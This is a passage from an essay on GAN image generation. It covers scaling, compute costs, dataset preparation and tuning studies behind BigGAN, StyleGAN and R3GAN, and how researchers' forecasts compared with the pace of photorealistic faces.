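The three design changes accounted for more of the improvement when Brock and colleagues trained BigGAN on part of JFT-300M, Google's private image collection. All of these models used batches of 2,048 and made images 256 pixels wide. The design changes alone lowered FID from 48.4 to 23.5, and widening the layers lowered it to 18.8 and then to 13.8. The design changes therefore brought 72% of the improvement. On ImageNet, starting from the same batch size and layer width, the design changes and the wider layers had contributed about equally.

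How much a larger network helped also depended on the amount of data. Brock and colleagues found that doubling the original width improved results on JFT-300M, but widening the network that far brought no benefit on ImageNet. Training also remained stable for hundreds of thousands of steps on JFT-300M, but tended to collapse on ImageNet.

One likely reason is that ImageNet had become too small for these networks. When Brock and colleagues tested trained discriminators on real photographs, they found that the discriminators had memorised the training collection. The discriminators classified more than 98% of the training photographs correctly, but only 50–55% of photographs they had not seen, which is no better than guessing. Brock and colleagues did not consider this a fault in itself, because a discriminator is meant to give the generator useful corrections, but they suggested that larger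 collections might partly solve the instability.

### What a training run cost

The papers report the hardware and time for the main models of 2017 and 2018. The table shows the number of processors multiplied by the number of days. The figures for Glow, which is not a GAN, come from Odena.

| Model | Date | Image width | Hardware | Time | Processor-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | October 2017 | 1,024 | 8 GPUs | 4 days | 32 |
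| Glow | July 2018 | 256 | 40 GPUs | 2 weeks | 560 |
| BigGAN | September 2018 | 128 | 128 TPU cores | 1–2 days | 128–256 |
| BigGAN | September 2018 | 512 | 512 TPU cores | 1–2 days | 512–1,024 |
| StyleGAN | December 2018 | 1,024 | 8 GPUs | About a week | 56 |

A GPU is a graphics processor, and a TPU is a chip that Google designed for neural networks. A day on a TPU core is not the same amount of computing as a day on a GPU, so BigGAN's computing time can't be compared directly with that of the others.

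Progressive GAN and StyleGAN were trained on the same model of GPU. StyleGAN used less than twice as much computation, and its FID on FFHQ was 45% lower. Both could be trained on a single eight-GPU machine, so the best generated portraits of 2018 did not depend on exceptional computing power. BigGAN needed a large cluster, and its ablation suggests that much of its improvement on ImageNet came from the scale this allowed.

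These figures cover one successful run and leave out earlier failures and trial settings. Published scores can also reflect luck. Karras and colleagues reported a record Inception Score of 8.80 for Progressive GAN on CIFAR-10, but the average over ten runs was 8.56. They admitted that "one can be lucky with individual runs (as we were)".

### Glow used more computing for smaller faces

If computing power had been the main cause of progress, other methods should have produced equally good faces with as much of it. Odena tested this roughly by comparing Progressive GAN with the model in *Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018). Glow is a flow model, which turns random numbers into an image through a series of reversible steps. Running the steps backwards gives the exact probability of any image, which a GAN cannot calculate.

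Glow used about 17 times as much GPU time as Progressive GAN. It trained on 40 GPUs for 14 days, or 560 GPU-days, while Progressive GAN trained on 8 GPUs for 4 days, or 32 GPU-days. Glow also had about 200 million parameters, compared with 46 million for Progressive GAN. Yet its faces were 256 pixels wide instead of 1,024, so they had one sixteenth as many pixels. Kingma and Dhariwal had also simplified Glow's task by training it on images with 32 levels of each colour instead of the usual 256, which improved visual quality but made colours slightly less accurate.

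Odena warned that the comparison was imperfect, partly because progressive growing might also have reduced the computation needed to train flow models. But progressive growing can't account for the whole gap. Karras and colleagues estimated that it made training 5.4 times faster, and without that speedup Progressive GAN might still have needed only about 173 GPU-days, less than a third of Glow's total.

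Odena suggested two other reasons. One is that a flow model's training penalty is unlimited if it gives any training image a probability of zero, while a GAN can ignore some kinds of image with a much smaller penalty. The other is that reversible steps may be an inefficient way to represent images. Under either explanation, GANs produced more realistic images on the same hardware partly because they did not have to calculate probabilities or cover every kind of image.

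### How Nvidia prepared the face photographs

Most public image collections that GAN researchers had used contained pictures between 32 and 480 pixels wide. To train Progressive GAN on megapixel portraits, Karras and colleagues had to make a suitable collection first. They started with the 202,599 original photographs in CelebA, which ranged from 43 by 55 pixels to 6,732 by 8,984. Some showed crowds and others only part of a face. They turned these into CelebA-HQ as follows:

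1. Run each photograph through a neural network that removes compression damage.
2. Enlarge it fourfold with a second network that adds plausible detail.
3. If the face is too close to the edge, extend the picture with a mirror image of itself and blur the added area so that it looks like an out-of-focus background.
4. Use the positions of the eyes and mouth to rotate and crop the picture, so that every face has a similar size and position.
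5. Resize the result to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.
6. Score every picture for sharpness and for patterns such as printing dots, and keep the best 30,000.

The last step discarded 85% of the photographs. The team chose the cutoff as a compromise between quality and variety.

The network in the second step had been trained against a discriminator, as a GAN's generator is. Some of the fine detail in CelebA-HQ, especially in pictures that started out small, therefore came from a neural network, and Progressive GAN learned to produce skin and hair partly from these generated examples.

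FFHQ started with better photographs. Karras and colleagues kept only pictures with permissive licences, used automatic filters to remove unsuitable ones, aligned the 70,000 portraits and paid workers to check them. They noted that the collection inherited the biases of Flickr's users.

Cleaning and aligning the training photographs made the generated portraits look more real, because GANs copy the faults in their training images and do better when the layout is predictable. FID can't show how much the cleaning helped, because it compares the output with the training photographs. A generator trained on blurred photographs can therefore score well by producing blurred faces.

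Generated portraits looked far more convincing than images of other subjects, even though the models learned from far fewer photographs. ImageNet has about 17 times as many photographs as FFHQ, and the part of JFT-300M that BigGAN used has nearly 10,000 times as many as CelebA-HQ. For faces, having clean photographs that were similar to each other mattered more than having a large number of them.

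### Researchers and shared code

Research on GANs grew quickly after 2015. Goodfellow said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that DCGAN had begun a "Cambrian explosion", because many later models built on its dependable design. By 2022, *StudioGAN* (Kang, Shin and Park, 2022), a shared software library, could reproduce 30 GANs from interchangeable parts, including 7 network designs and 12 ways of regularising training.

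Researchers could build directly on each other's work. The Progressive GAN team released its code, its trained networks and the means to reproduce the CelebA-HQ dataset. StyleGAN started from that code and kept most of the training settings, and Kingma and Dhariwal used CelebA-HQ for Glow. On ImageNet, BigGAN adapted the self-attention GAN's network, which came from Miyato and colleagues. Each team could therefore work on improvements instead of repeating the long search for a design that would train at all.

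Goodfellow was unsure in 2019 whether GANs led because they were a better method. Many of the best images came from GANs, but he said it was hard to tell how much of this depended on "who's studying which type of algorithm". GANs had attracted people with expertise in graphics and art. He also suggested that GANs may have led because they used computing power more efficiently, or because their training favored realistic samples over accurate probabilities. The Glow comparison supports the efficiency explanation, but it doesn't rule out an effect of expertise, because Progressive GAN came from a team at a graphics company and benefited from several years of work on GANs.

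### Lucic and colleagues: new formulas or better tuning?

Much of the research effort went into new training formulas. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues tested whether these formulas were better or had just received more tuning. They compared seven formulas, including both versions from Goodfellow's 2014 paper, plus a VAE. All the models except BEGAN used the same network design, similar to DCGAN's. BEGAN's discriminator works differently, so they matched its network size approximately.

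The team trained each model on four collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. For each combination, they tried 100 random settings of the learning rate and other options, chose the one with the lowest FID, and trained it 50 more times from different random starting points. The experiments would take a single GPU almost seven years. This is the average FID for the best settings, leaving out runs that failed badly:

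| Training formula | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN, first version | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Original GAN, improved version | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Least squares | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
| Wasserstein with clipping | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| Wasserstein with gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 | 27.7 | 69.8 | 42.3 |
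| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |
| VAE | 23.8 | 58.7 | 155.7 | 85.7 |

No formula was best on all four collections, and Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any consistently beat the improved 2014 version. They concluded that most GANs could reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, which suggested that improvements might come more from computing budgets than from fundamental changes to the algorithm. A weaker formula with a large tuning budget could beat a stronger one with a small budget. Researchers who tuned their new method more carefully than the older ones could therefore have reported progress that was due to tuning.

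The results on CelebA varied more than "similar" suggests. The gradient penalty lowered FID there from 55.0 to 30.0, a fall of 45%, the same proportion as the fall from Progressive GAN to StyleGAN on FFHQ. But the same formula was the worst of the GANs on MNIST, so choosing a formula to suit the collection may matter more than finding the best one overall.

The VAE scored worst on every collection, although it received the same amount of tuning. This is some evidence that GANs did not lead only because people worked harder on them, but it is limited because all the models used a network design that GAN researchers had developed.

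The study used small pictures and essentially one network design, so it could not measure the benefit of the largest advances in GAN images, such as progressive growing, self-attention and StyleGAN's generator. Lucic and colleagues warned that larger and more complex images might need bigger networks and reveal larger differences between the formulas. A better formula can also help by making new designs trainable, as Gulrajani and colleagues had found with the gradient penalty. A follow-up by Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2018), extended the comparison to network designs and ways of stabilising training, and came with code and trained models.

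### R3GAN: fewer tricks and a modern network

Later work showed how much network design itself could matter. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) removed ten features from StyleGAN2, including the mapping network, styles, noise and the measure of variety within a batch. They then rebuilt it into a simpler model called R3GAN. Every version had roughly the same number of parameters and trained on the same number of 256-pixel-wide FFHQ photographs.

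| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| Ten features removed | 12.46 |
| New training formula | 11.65 |
| Residual networks | 9.95 |
| Wider layers at similar cost | 7.51 |
| Widest layers moved to the middle of each block | 7.05 |

The new formula scores each generated image relative to a real one. In an ordinary GAN, the generator can succeed by moving all its images just past a single boundary between fake and real, even if the images are all alike. Comparing pairs in effect puts a boundary near each real image, so the generator has to produce images near all of them. The formula also penalises the discriminator when small changes to a real or generated image change its output sharply.

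Huang and colleagues tested this on pictures that each combine three handwritten digits, for 1,000 possible combinations. Training failed when the penalty applied only to real images, as in StyleGAN. When generated images were penalized too, the ordinary GAN formula produced 693 of the combinations and the new formula all 1,000.

The new formula accounts for 15% of the fall in FID from 12.46 to 7.05, and the network changes account for the rest. Lucic and colleagues similarly found that changing the formula on a network that already works often makes little difference. But Huang and colleagues say the formula made training stable enough to change the network, so it was probably more important than the 15% suggests. Some of the gain from the network changes may be due to size, since the generator grew from 18.9 million parameters in the stripped version to 23.1 million in the final one. Even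 so, the final generator was smaller than StyleGAN2's, which had 24.8 million.

Huang and colleagues' results show that better design can improve images without a larger network or longer training. They also show that good portraits did not require StyleGAN2's features. The skip connections that had helped StyleGAN2's generator made Huang and colleagues' generator slightly worse, raising FID from 9.95 to 10.17. Karras and colleagues had concluded that a residual design harmed the generator, but Huang and colleagues found that it helped when they built the blocks differently. An ablation can therefore undervalue a good idea because of how researchers implemented it.

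R3GAN also beat BigGAN-deep on ImageNet pictures 64 pixels wide, with an FID of 2.09 compared with 4.06. Huang and colleagues had not yet tested it on larger ImageNet pictures, so it is unclear how much less scale BigGAN would have needed with a better network.

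## What researchers expected, and who was surprised

The claim that GANs improved faster than experts expected depends on when experts thought a result would arrive and when it did. The actual date is fairly well established. For portraits, it was December 2018 for thumbnails and December 2019 for selected large pictures.

There is much less evidence for the first date. Without a dated forecast, the next best evidence is a researcher calling a task difficult before anyone had done it, though "difficult" could mean two years away or twenty. Remarks made after the result are even weaker evidence, because people often misremember what they used to think.

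### Surveys, forecasters and prediction sites

None of the best-known AI forecasts from before 2019 seem to cover the realism of photographic images. The nearest are in a survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them replied in May and June 2016. The survey asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, with each question going to a random subset of respondents. Four of the milestones involve generating sound or video:

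| Milestone | Respondents | Years until a 50% chance | Expected around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a text aloud so well that an expert listener can't tell it from a voice actor | 43 | 9.0 | 2025 |
| Produce a song that passes for a new one by a particular artist | 41 | 10.8 | 2027 |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 38 | 11.4 | 2027 |
| Turn a short video of a scene into a realistic video from a very different angle | 42 | 11.6 | 2028 |

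The video question is the closest to photographic realism, but it describes a different task. The system would have to work out the three-dimensional shape of a real place and show it correctly from a new position, while a GAN portrait only has to look like someone who could exist. Grace and colleagues didn't ask about portraits, but researchers who thought convincing voices and songs were about a decade away may have thought the same about portraits, in which case StyleGAN2 came some six years early.

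The answer to such a question would also have been rough, because forecasts can depend on how a question is worded. When asked about human-level AI, some respondents gave the year by which it would reach a given probability, and others gave its probability by a given year. The first group predicted it about 29% sooner, although the two questions are logically equivalent.

In mid-2016, two thirds of the respondents thought machine learning had progressed faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, and only 10% thought the opposite. The median career was six years, so many of them were comparing about the last three years with the three before.

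Miles Brundage, who later led the malicious use report, published forecasts with confidence levels in January 2017. They covered Atari games, Go, StarCraft, speech recognition and transfer learning, which means reusing what a system learned on one task for another. None was about generated images. Brundage had also searched his old tweets for words such as "predict" and "expect", and the forecasts he listed from 2013 to 2016 were mostly about robots, games, speech and hardware.

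A year later, Brundage (2018) checked the results in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*. Seven forecasts had come true and four had not, and all four failures overestimated progress. His Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability he gave and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it did not), was 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 he would have scored by giving every event a 50% chance. He noted that some of his forecasts could only have erred by being too optimistic, since they had no upper limit. He also blamed some of the errors on trusting a few experts who were bullish about AI. We can't infer from so few forecasts, all on other subjects, what he would have predicted for images, but they show that people who follow AI closely don't always underestimate its progress.

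Brundage recommended two other resources, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's AI Progress Measurement project and the forecasting site Metaculus. The foundation's project tracked results researchers had already achieved, so it offered trends rather than forecasts. Brundage and colleagues took their graph of image recognition from it in August 2017, but for image generation they printed only the row of faces.

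Metaculus collected probabilities on some AI questions. On one, *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations*, 141 forecasters gave a 40% chance that a training run would reach about 6 × 10²³ operations before the end of 2018, which did not happen. There appears to be no Metaculus question from those years about whether generated images would pass for photographs.

### Forecasts in the press

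The best advance forecast comes from an article about fake video. The Economist's *Fake news* (1 July 2017) reports that Goodfellow, "when pressed for an estimate", suggested that very plausible YouTube fakes might be possible within three years. Others thought it might take longer, but all agreed that it would happen eventually. Goodfellow gave the interview before he moved from OpenAI to Google, so his estimate was somewhat older than the article.

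At that time, GANs could generate postage-stamp-sized images of birds from a written description. The artist Mike Tyka, of Google, had made faces 768 pixels wide, which the article describes as more than twice as big as anything before. Progressive GAN's megapixel portraits appeared four months later.

Goodfellow's three-year estimate ran to mid-2020. Fake video is usually harder to make than a fake still, because it also has to move convincingly, so he presumably expected plausible still portraits sooner than that. StyleGAN2 came out in December 2019, which fits that expectation. The inference from video to stills is loose, because a YouTube clip can be small and blurry and can start from real footage. Still, Goodfellow, the only GAN researcher with a dated estimate on record, expected fast progress.

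The Economist also noted that software had cut its error rate in classifying photographs from 25% to a few percent in five years, and wrote that image generation was "expected to make similar progress". It did not name anyone who expected this. If similar progress was meant to take a similar time, the forecast was for about 2022. Portraits got there sooner, but for images in general that date does not clearly underestimate the pace of progress.

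*The Future of Forgeries* (2017), a blog post from the same month, quotes another forecast with a timeline, from an article on how AI would make forgery easier. The article suggested that, at the current pace, realistic audio forgeries might fool the untrained ear in as little as two or three years, and forgeries might fool some types of forensic analysis in five or ten. The quoted passage doesn't estimate when forgeries would fool the untrained eye, which is what the row of faces is about.

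The boldest forecast came from a journalist, Sandra Upson, who wrote about AI-generated media for a set of predictions for 2018 by Backchannel, a section of Wired. Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Is Killing the Uncanny Valley and Our Grasp On Reality* introduces her article with the prediction that in 2018 such media would look and sound "completely real". For faces, this came true only in December and only for thumbnails, so the pace would have disappointed anyone who relied on the forecast.

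### What researchers thought was difficult

Researchers more often called a problem hard than predicted when it would be solved. The first recorded doubt about GANs came on the night in 2014 when Goodfellow thought of them. As he told Bauman, his fellow students wanted to judge generated pictures by a long list of statistics, such as the average brightness, the correlation between every pair of pixels and the product of every three. A picture of 1,000 pixels contains about 166 million groups of three, too many for the graphics processors of the time. Goodfellow suggested having a second network learn what to check, and the students replied that training one network was hard enough.

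Goodfellow said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he would probably have rejected the idea for GANs if he had thought of it at lunchtime instead of after a few drinks. The others in the lab doubted that training would work at all, because they expected the discriminator and generator to get out of sync, as the two processes had in their Boltzmann machines. The first experiment proved them wrong that same night, but there is no record of how realistic they expected generated faces to be four years later.

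The story also comes mainly from Goodfellow's memory, and some details have changed. In 2020 he told The Batch that he thought the first GAN had trained for tens of minutes before it produced recognisable digits. In 2025 he told Bauman it took two minutes. The discrepancy matters little for the history of GANs, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on anyone's later account of what they had expected.

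The 2014 paper made modest claims. Goodfellow and his co-authors said they had shown that the approach was viable, and they listed possible extensions. These included controlling what kind of image the generator produces, finding the latent vector that matches a given image, using GANs to train classifiers with few labelled examples, and speeding up training. Researchers later did much of this, but nothing on the list predicted photographic realism.

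Goodfellow's tutorial at the end of 2016 openly showed how bad GAN images could be, with examples of animals that had the wrong number of body parts, animals that looked flat, and a cow that seemed to be standing on two legs and on four at once. These were images of ImageNet classes, where such faults were still common in 2018, so the tutorial was accurate in presenting them as open problems. It did not predict when they would be solved.

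Later papers open in a similar way. The Progressive GAN paper of October 2017 describes GAN images as sharp but small and limited in variety, and the training as unstable. The BigGAN paper, a year later, calls high-resolution, varied images from collections such as ImageNet "an elusive goal". Both teams wrote these sentences after they had their results, and researchers have a reason to stress how hard a problem was before they made progress on it. But the descriptions were fair, since outsiders said much the same. In an October 2017 issue of the newsletter Import AI, *Better synthetic images heralds a Fake News future*, Clark (2017) also noted that GAN training was unstable and that earlier methods had struggled with high resolutions. These descriptions show where the field stood, but not how long anyone thought the next step would take.

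The most useful statement of this kind came from Alec Radford, the lead author of the DCGAN paper, in Scientific American's *Spot the Fake* (1 April 2018). Radford said that GANs could produce images that were "realistic-looking at a glance" but still had a long way to go before true photo-realism, and that high-quality video was even further away. The statement is useful because Radford was a leading expert, was talking about realism itself, and spoke before the result.

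Whether Radford was too pessimistic depends on what he meant by photo-realism. He was right if he meant pictures of any kind, as BigGAN's failures showed later that year. But if he meant portraits, thumbnails from StyleGAN fooled careful judges eight months later, and selected full-size faces from StyleGAN2 passed as real 20 months later. Many people would not call that a long way, but Radford gave no date, and he might have considered two years a long time in a field moving this fast. The Progressive GAN team had used almost the same words about their own portraits in 2017 but added that convincing realism might now be within reach, so for them "a long way" did not mean a remote prospect.

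### Praise and early confidence

Some researchers were enthusiastic about GANs well before the images were good. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, praised them in 2016. MIT Technology Review's *The GANfather* (2018) includes an undated quote from LeCun calling GANs "the coolest idea in deep learning in the last 20 years", and quotes Andrew Ng, the former chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, calling them "a significant and fundamental advance".

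This praise was about the method, though it is sometimes taken as a sign that experts saw the progress in images coming. According to Scientific American, LeCun and his colleague Soumith Chintala wanted to use the method to build systems that could reason, predict and plan. They tested a generator by giving it four frames of video and asking for the next two. Someone could think GANs were the best idea in decades because they might help machines learn common sense, without having any opinion about when portraits would look real.

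Goodfellow was confident too, at least as he remembered it in 2025. He recalled telling his girlfriend, the night he stayed up to finish the 2014 paper, that GANs would be "bigger than Maxout", a type of neural network he had introduced in the most cited paper of a major 2013 conference. So he expected GANs to outdo a successful conference paper, which is much more modest than expecting a new industry of synthetic images.

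The first pictures gave him some grounds for this, especially those based on CIFAR-10, although nobody could recognise an object in them. He told The Batch that they were "an exciting, new kind of crap", and on the podcast he compared the way researchers studied such failures to reading tea leaves. People who had looked at bad samples for years could see that these were bad in a different way, which showed only that the method was worth pursuing.

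He told Bauman that LAPGAN, about a year after the first paper, convinced him that GANs were "definitely going to go somewhere", and that DCGAN, in November 2015, showed that they already were. If his account is accurate, the person who knew the method best had expected rapid progress since 2015, which is consistent with the estimate he gave The Economist in 2017.

### What people said after the results

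Clark's newsletter appeared within days of the Progressive GAN paper. Clark praised the "remarkable quality" of the images and wrote that some of the examples, which he noted were cherry-picked, were indistinguishable from photographs at first inspection. He was certain that people would use GANs to make fake news, though he thought it was still fairly difficult to fake a compromising portrait of a world leader. He did not say, however, that he had expected such images to take longer.

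The malicious use report, which Clark co-wrote, came out four months later. It grew out of a workshop in February 2017, before Progressive GAN existed, so the most impressive face in the report was newer than the discussions that started the project. This might have surprised the participants, but Brundage and colleagues did not mention any earlier expectation. When they called progress in image generation "even more striking" than in image recognition, they were comparing two results. They also wrote that it would "not be surprising" if AI systems soon became competent at more tasks relevant to security.

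In April 2019 Odena wrote that improvements were arriving "almost too quickly to keep up with", which is probably the strongest statement of its kind from a GAN researcher. He was referring to four ImageNet models from 2016 to 2018, two of which he had helped to develop. He was describing what it was like to work in a fast-moving field, and a researcher can have trouble keeping up with new papers even when he expected them. In the same article he predicted that GANs would eventually work as well on other kinds of continuous data as they had on images, but again gave no date.

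On the podcast in 2019, Lex Fridman asked Goodfellow whether it ever blew his mind that GANs worked. Goodfellow answered that generative models should, in theory, only memorise their training pictures, and it seemed "unreasonable" to him that they created new images as well as they did. He was puzzled about why GANs worked, and didn't comment on how quickly the pictures had improved.

### Who was surprised

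The evidence mostly suggests that the pace did not surprise the inventors. Goodfellow's one dated estimate was optimistic, and in later interviews he named other surprises. When The Batch asked him in 2020 whether anything about GANs' development had surprised him, he said that many items on the 2014 list of future work had come true. He had not anticipated one big category, translation between kinds of image, such as turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra without training on matched pairs. In 2025 he told Bauman that "the longevity was more surprising than the popularity". He had expected GANs to be "the flavor of the year", because most leading machine learning methods did not last long, but they stayed popular for at least five years.

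His fame surprised him as well. MIT Technology Review reported in February 2018 that he found it "a little surreal". In these remarks, he never mentions being surprised by how soon generated faces became realistic. He chose what to mention in the interviews, so StyleGAN could have surprised him too, but he had several chances to say so.

The evidence that other AI researchers were surprised is stronger, though still thin. The Economist reported that some people expected convincing fakes to take longer than Goodfellow did, but it didn't name them or give their dates. Radford's comment in 2018 suggests that at least one leading researcher thought realism was further away than it turned out to be for portraits. Odena's remark shows that the pace felt extraordinary to someone working in the field. Many researchers in 2014 or 2015 would quite plausibly have predicted a date well after 2018 for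 photographic portraits, but no one seems to have asked them.

Ngo's claim that very few people predicted anything near the speed of AI progress appears to be literally true for GAN images, because hardly anyone published a prediction of any speed. But a lack of forecasts doesn't show that experts were wrong, as forecasts that turned out too slow would.

Forensic experts, who check whether pictures and videos are genuine, sounded more worried than surprised. Hany Farid, then at Dartmouth College, was developing ways to spot fake videos from slight changes in facial colour as a person breathes. He told MIT Technology Review in February 2018 that GANs would adapt to such tests, and that "we're fundamentally in a weak position". In 2017 The Economist had described similar preparations at Amnesty International, whose staff mostly caught old videos relabelled as new atrocities but would have to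 watch for generated ones. There is no record of these experts misjudging how soon better fakes would arrive, though they could have done so even while preparing for them.

The public is the group most likely to have been surprised, but there is the least direct evidence of its surprise. In early 2019 Jevin West and Carl Bergstrom of the University of Washington launched the website Whichfaceisreal.com. According to the World Economic Forum (2019), they meant it to call attention to AI's ability to fake photographs of faces well enough to fool people. They evidently thought that many people did not know about this. Goodfellow had a similar view, and predicted on the podcast a "bumpy cultural transition" over the next few years as people encountered the idea of very realistic fake video and audio. He thought that 20 years later most people would understand that a video alone proves nothing.

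Both are experts' opinions about the public, not measurements of what people had believed beforehand. Tests in which people mistake generated faces for real ones don't measure this either, because someone can fail to spot a fake while knowing that such fakes exist. Most people had probably never thought about when a computer would be able to invent a convincing face, so a row of five portraits could startle them without contradicting any expectation.

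## Why the pace was hard to foresee

Hardly anyone published a forecast of when generated images would look real, so there is little recorded surprise to explain. But many researchers in 2014 or 2015 would plausibly have expected photorealistic portraits to arrive well after 2018, and five explanations could account for that. Each implies something we can check against the record, such as when people should have been most surprised or which kinds of pictures should have improved first.

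### Earlier models had failed on colour photographs

People tend to judge a new method by how earlier ones turned out, and in 2014 the record was poor. Padala and Gujar (2018) note in their survey of the theory, *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, that Boltzmann machines and VAEs produced blurry images and failed on more complex datasets such as CIFAR-10. Goodfellow's lab mates doubted GANs because they had seen these problems with Boltzmann machines. Drawing a general lesson from their mistake, Goodfellow said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that it is often "really hard to predict ahead of time" how well a learning algorithm will perform, so researchers have to run the experiment.

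Theory was not much help in predicting the pace either. The 2014 paper proved that a GAN can in principle match the real distribution, but Padala and Gujar list several questions the proof leaves open: how large the networks must be, whether training reaches that match in a finite number of steps, and how many training images it takes. They call the performance of GANs "beyond expectation despite the major challenges in its theory". Their surprise is retrospective and concerns how well GANs worked compared with the theory, not how soon they did so.

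The old failures may also have been misleading because they involved different kinds of network. Goodfellow mentioned the Deep Image Prior experiment, in which a convolutional network that had not learned from any collection of images was useful for filling in missing parts of a picture. He took this to mean that the design of such networks captures something important about the structure of images. If so, the failures of other kinds of model were weak evidence of what a convolutional generator could do.

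If researchers were pessimistic mainly because of past failures, their pessimism should have faded after two GANs, LAPGAN and DCGAN, produced decent colour photographs in 2015. Goodfellow's recollections fit that pattern, but Radford, who had led the work on DCGAN, was still cautious in April 2018. Past failures can therefore explain the doubts of 2014 but not the caution of 2018.

The lab mates' doubts may also have been reasonable. If most new training methods fail, a researcher who doubts all of them will usually be right but will occasionally miss a success like GANs.

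### There was no trend to extend

GAN researchers had no equivalent of the yearly error rates that a forecaster could plot and extend in image recognition. Salimans and colleagues wrote in 2016 that GANs "lack an objective function", which made it difficult to compare models. A GAN's training score didn't solve this problem, because it only shows how each network is doing against its current opponent. According to Padala and Gujar, this score can get steadily worse while the pictures become realistic.

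Researchers could measure image quality with the Inception Score from 2016 and FID from 2017, but they needed several results to see a trend. *A Review of Learning with Deep Generative Models* (2018) credits Miyato and Koyama's February 2018 paper with the first high-quality images of all thousand ImageNet classes from a single GAN, so the series of such results was only months old when BigGAN appeared that September.

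If the lack of a measure was the main obstacle, a forecaster who had one should have done well. A backtest can check this, by making a forecast from what people knew at an earlier date and comparing it with what happened. In mid-2018 the two latest records for the Inception Score on ImageNet were 36.8, from February, and 52.5, from May. There are two simple ways to extend them:

- **Equal steps:** the score had risen by 15.7, so the next record would be 52.5 + 15.7 = 68.2.
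- **Equal ratios:** the score had grown by a factor of 1.427, so the next record would be 52.5 × 1.427 = 74.9.

The abstract of *Large scale GAN training for high fidelity natural image synthesis* reports 166.5 for BigGAN, more than twice either forecast.

But most of that miss comes from truncation, which makes images better but less varied. The two earlier records were set without it. The Inception Score doesn't penalise a lack of variety within a class, so truncation can raise it a lot. At the strongest useful truncation setting, the deeper version of BigGAN scored 253, but its FID worsened from 5.7 to about 25. Brock and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear how best to compare such a model with earlier ones, and reported results at several settings.

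The fairest comparison is with the original BigGAN without truncation, which scored 98.8. The last row of the table also adjusts for the time between records, because the two earlier records were three months apart and BigGAN came four months after the second.

| Way of extending the trend | Forecast | 166.5 (deeper, truncated) | 98.8 (original, no truncation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 68.2 | 2.4 times the forecast | 1.4 times |
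| Equal ratios | 74.9 | 2.2 times | 1.3 times |
| Equal ratios, adjusted for time | 84.3 | 2.0 times | 1.2 times |

After the correction, the trend's forecast is still too low, but no longer wildly wrong. The trend in FID gives an even better forecast. FID had fallen from 27.62 to 18.65, so another equal step would have brought it to 9.68, and BigGAN scored 8.7 without truncation. That success was partly luck, because the next equal step would have given 0.71 and the one after that a negative number, which is impossible for FID. Assuming equal ratios instead of equal steps avoids negative values but would have predicted 12.6 for BigGAN.

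A forecast from two points depends heavily on which points are chosen, though. AC-GAN scored 28.5 in October 2016. A forecaster who measured growth from AC-GAN to May 2018 would have found a much slower rate and predicted a score of only about 60 for September. The backtest also covers only ImageNet. Faces had no comparable scores before Progressive GAN, so nobody could have predicted it by extending a trend.

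The wrong measure could even have hidden the progress. When Zhou and colleagues tested four GANs on CIFAR-10, judges were wrong 13.2% of the time for WGAN-GP, 14.5% for BEGAN and 14.8% for Progressive GAN, differences too small to separate the three. StyleGAN, with truncation, reached 23.3%. Researchers running this test throughout 2017 would have seen almost no change, even though generated portraits reached a million pixels that year.

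The lack of a measure is a good explanation for why there were so few forecasts, but it is less clear that earlier measures would have made the forecasts accurate.

### The limit of human perception

Steady improvement can look sudden when people only notice whether an image fools them. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a generator's images get closer to real ones at a constant rate, so that d-prime, the measure of how well people tell the two apart, falls by one each year:

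| Year | d-prime | Accuracy in choosing the real image of a pair | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 99.8% | – |
| 2 | 3 | 98.3% | −1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 92.1% | −6.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 76.0% | −16.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 50.0% | −26.0 |

The generator improves by the same amount each year, but about 85% of the fall in accuracy at telling real images from generated ones comes in the last two years. When d-prime is 4, real and generated images give such different impressions that moving them a little closer causes few extra mistakes, but when it is 1, the impressions overlap so much that the same change causes many.

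If this explains the surprise about GANs, d-prime should have fallen fairly steadily. Zhou and colleagues ran tests with celebrity faces 64 pixels wide and reported the errors on real and generated images separately, so d-prime can be calculated. It was 3.7 for WGAN-GP and 2.6 for BEGAN, both from spring 2017; 0.5 for Progressive GAN, from October 2017; and zero for StyleGAN, from December 2018.

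D-prime fell unevenly, by 2.1 in the seven months between BEGAN and Progressive GAN and by only 0.5 in the next fourteen months. The comparison covers only four models, and StyleGAN had little room left to improve on this test. Still, the sudden improvement in 2017 seems to have been real, not just an effect of how people perceive images.

Human perception made the improvement in GAN images look bigger. D-prime measures how well people can tell real images from generated ones. When it falls from 2.6 to 0.5, their expected accuracy at picking the generated image from a pair drops from 97% to 64%. The same fall starting from 4 would have lowered accuracy only from 99.8% to about 91%, and most people would still have called the images obvious fakes.

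Progress also becomes hard to see again once people can only guess whether an image is real. While StyleGAN was training, the judges' error rate rose from 29.5% at an early stage to 45.9% at a later one. It reached only 50.3% by the end, although that last stretch was about three times as long.

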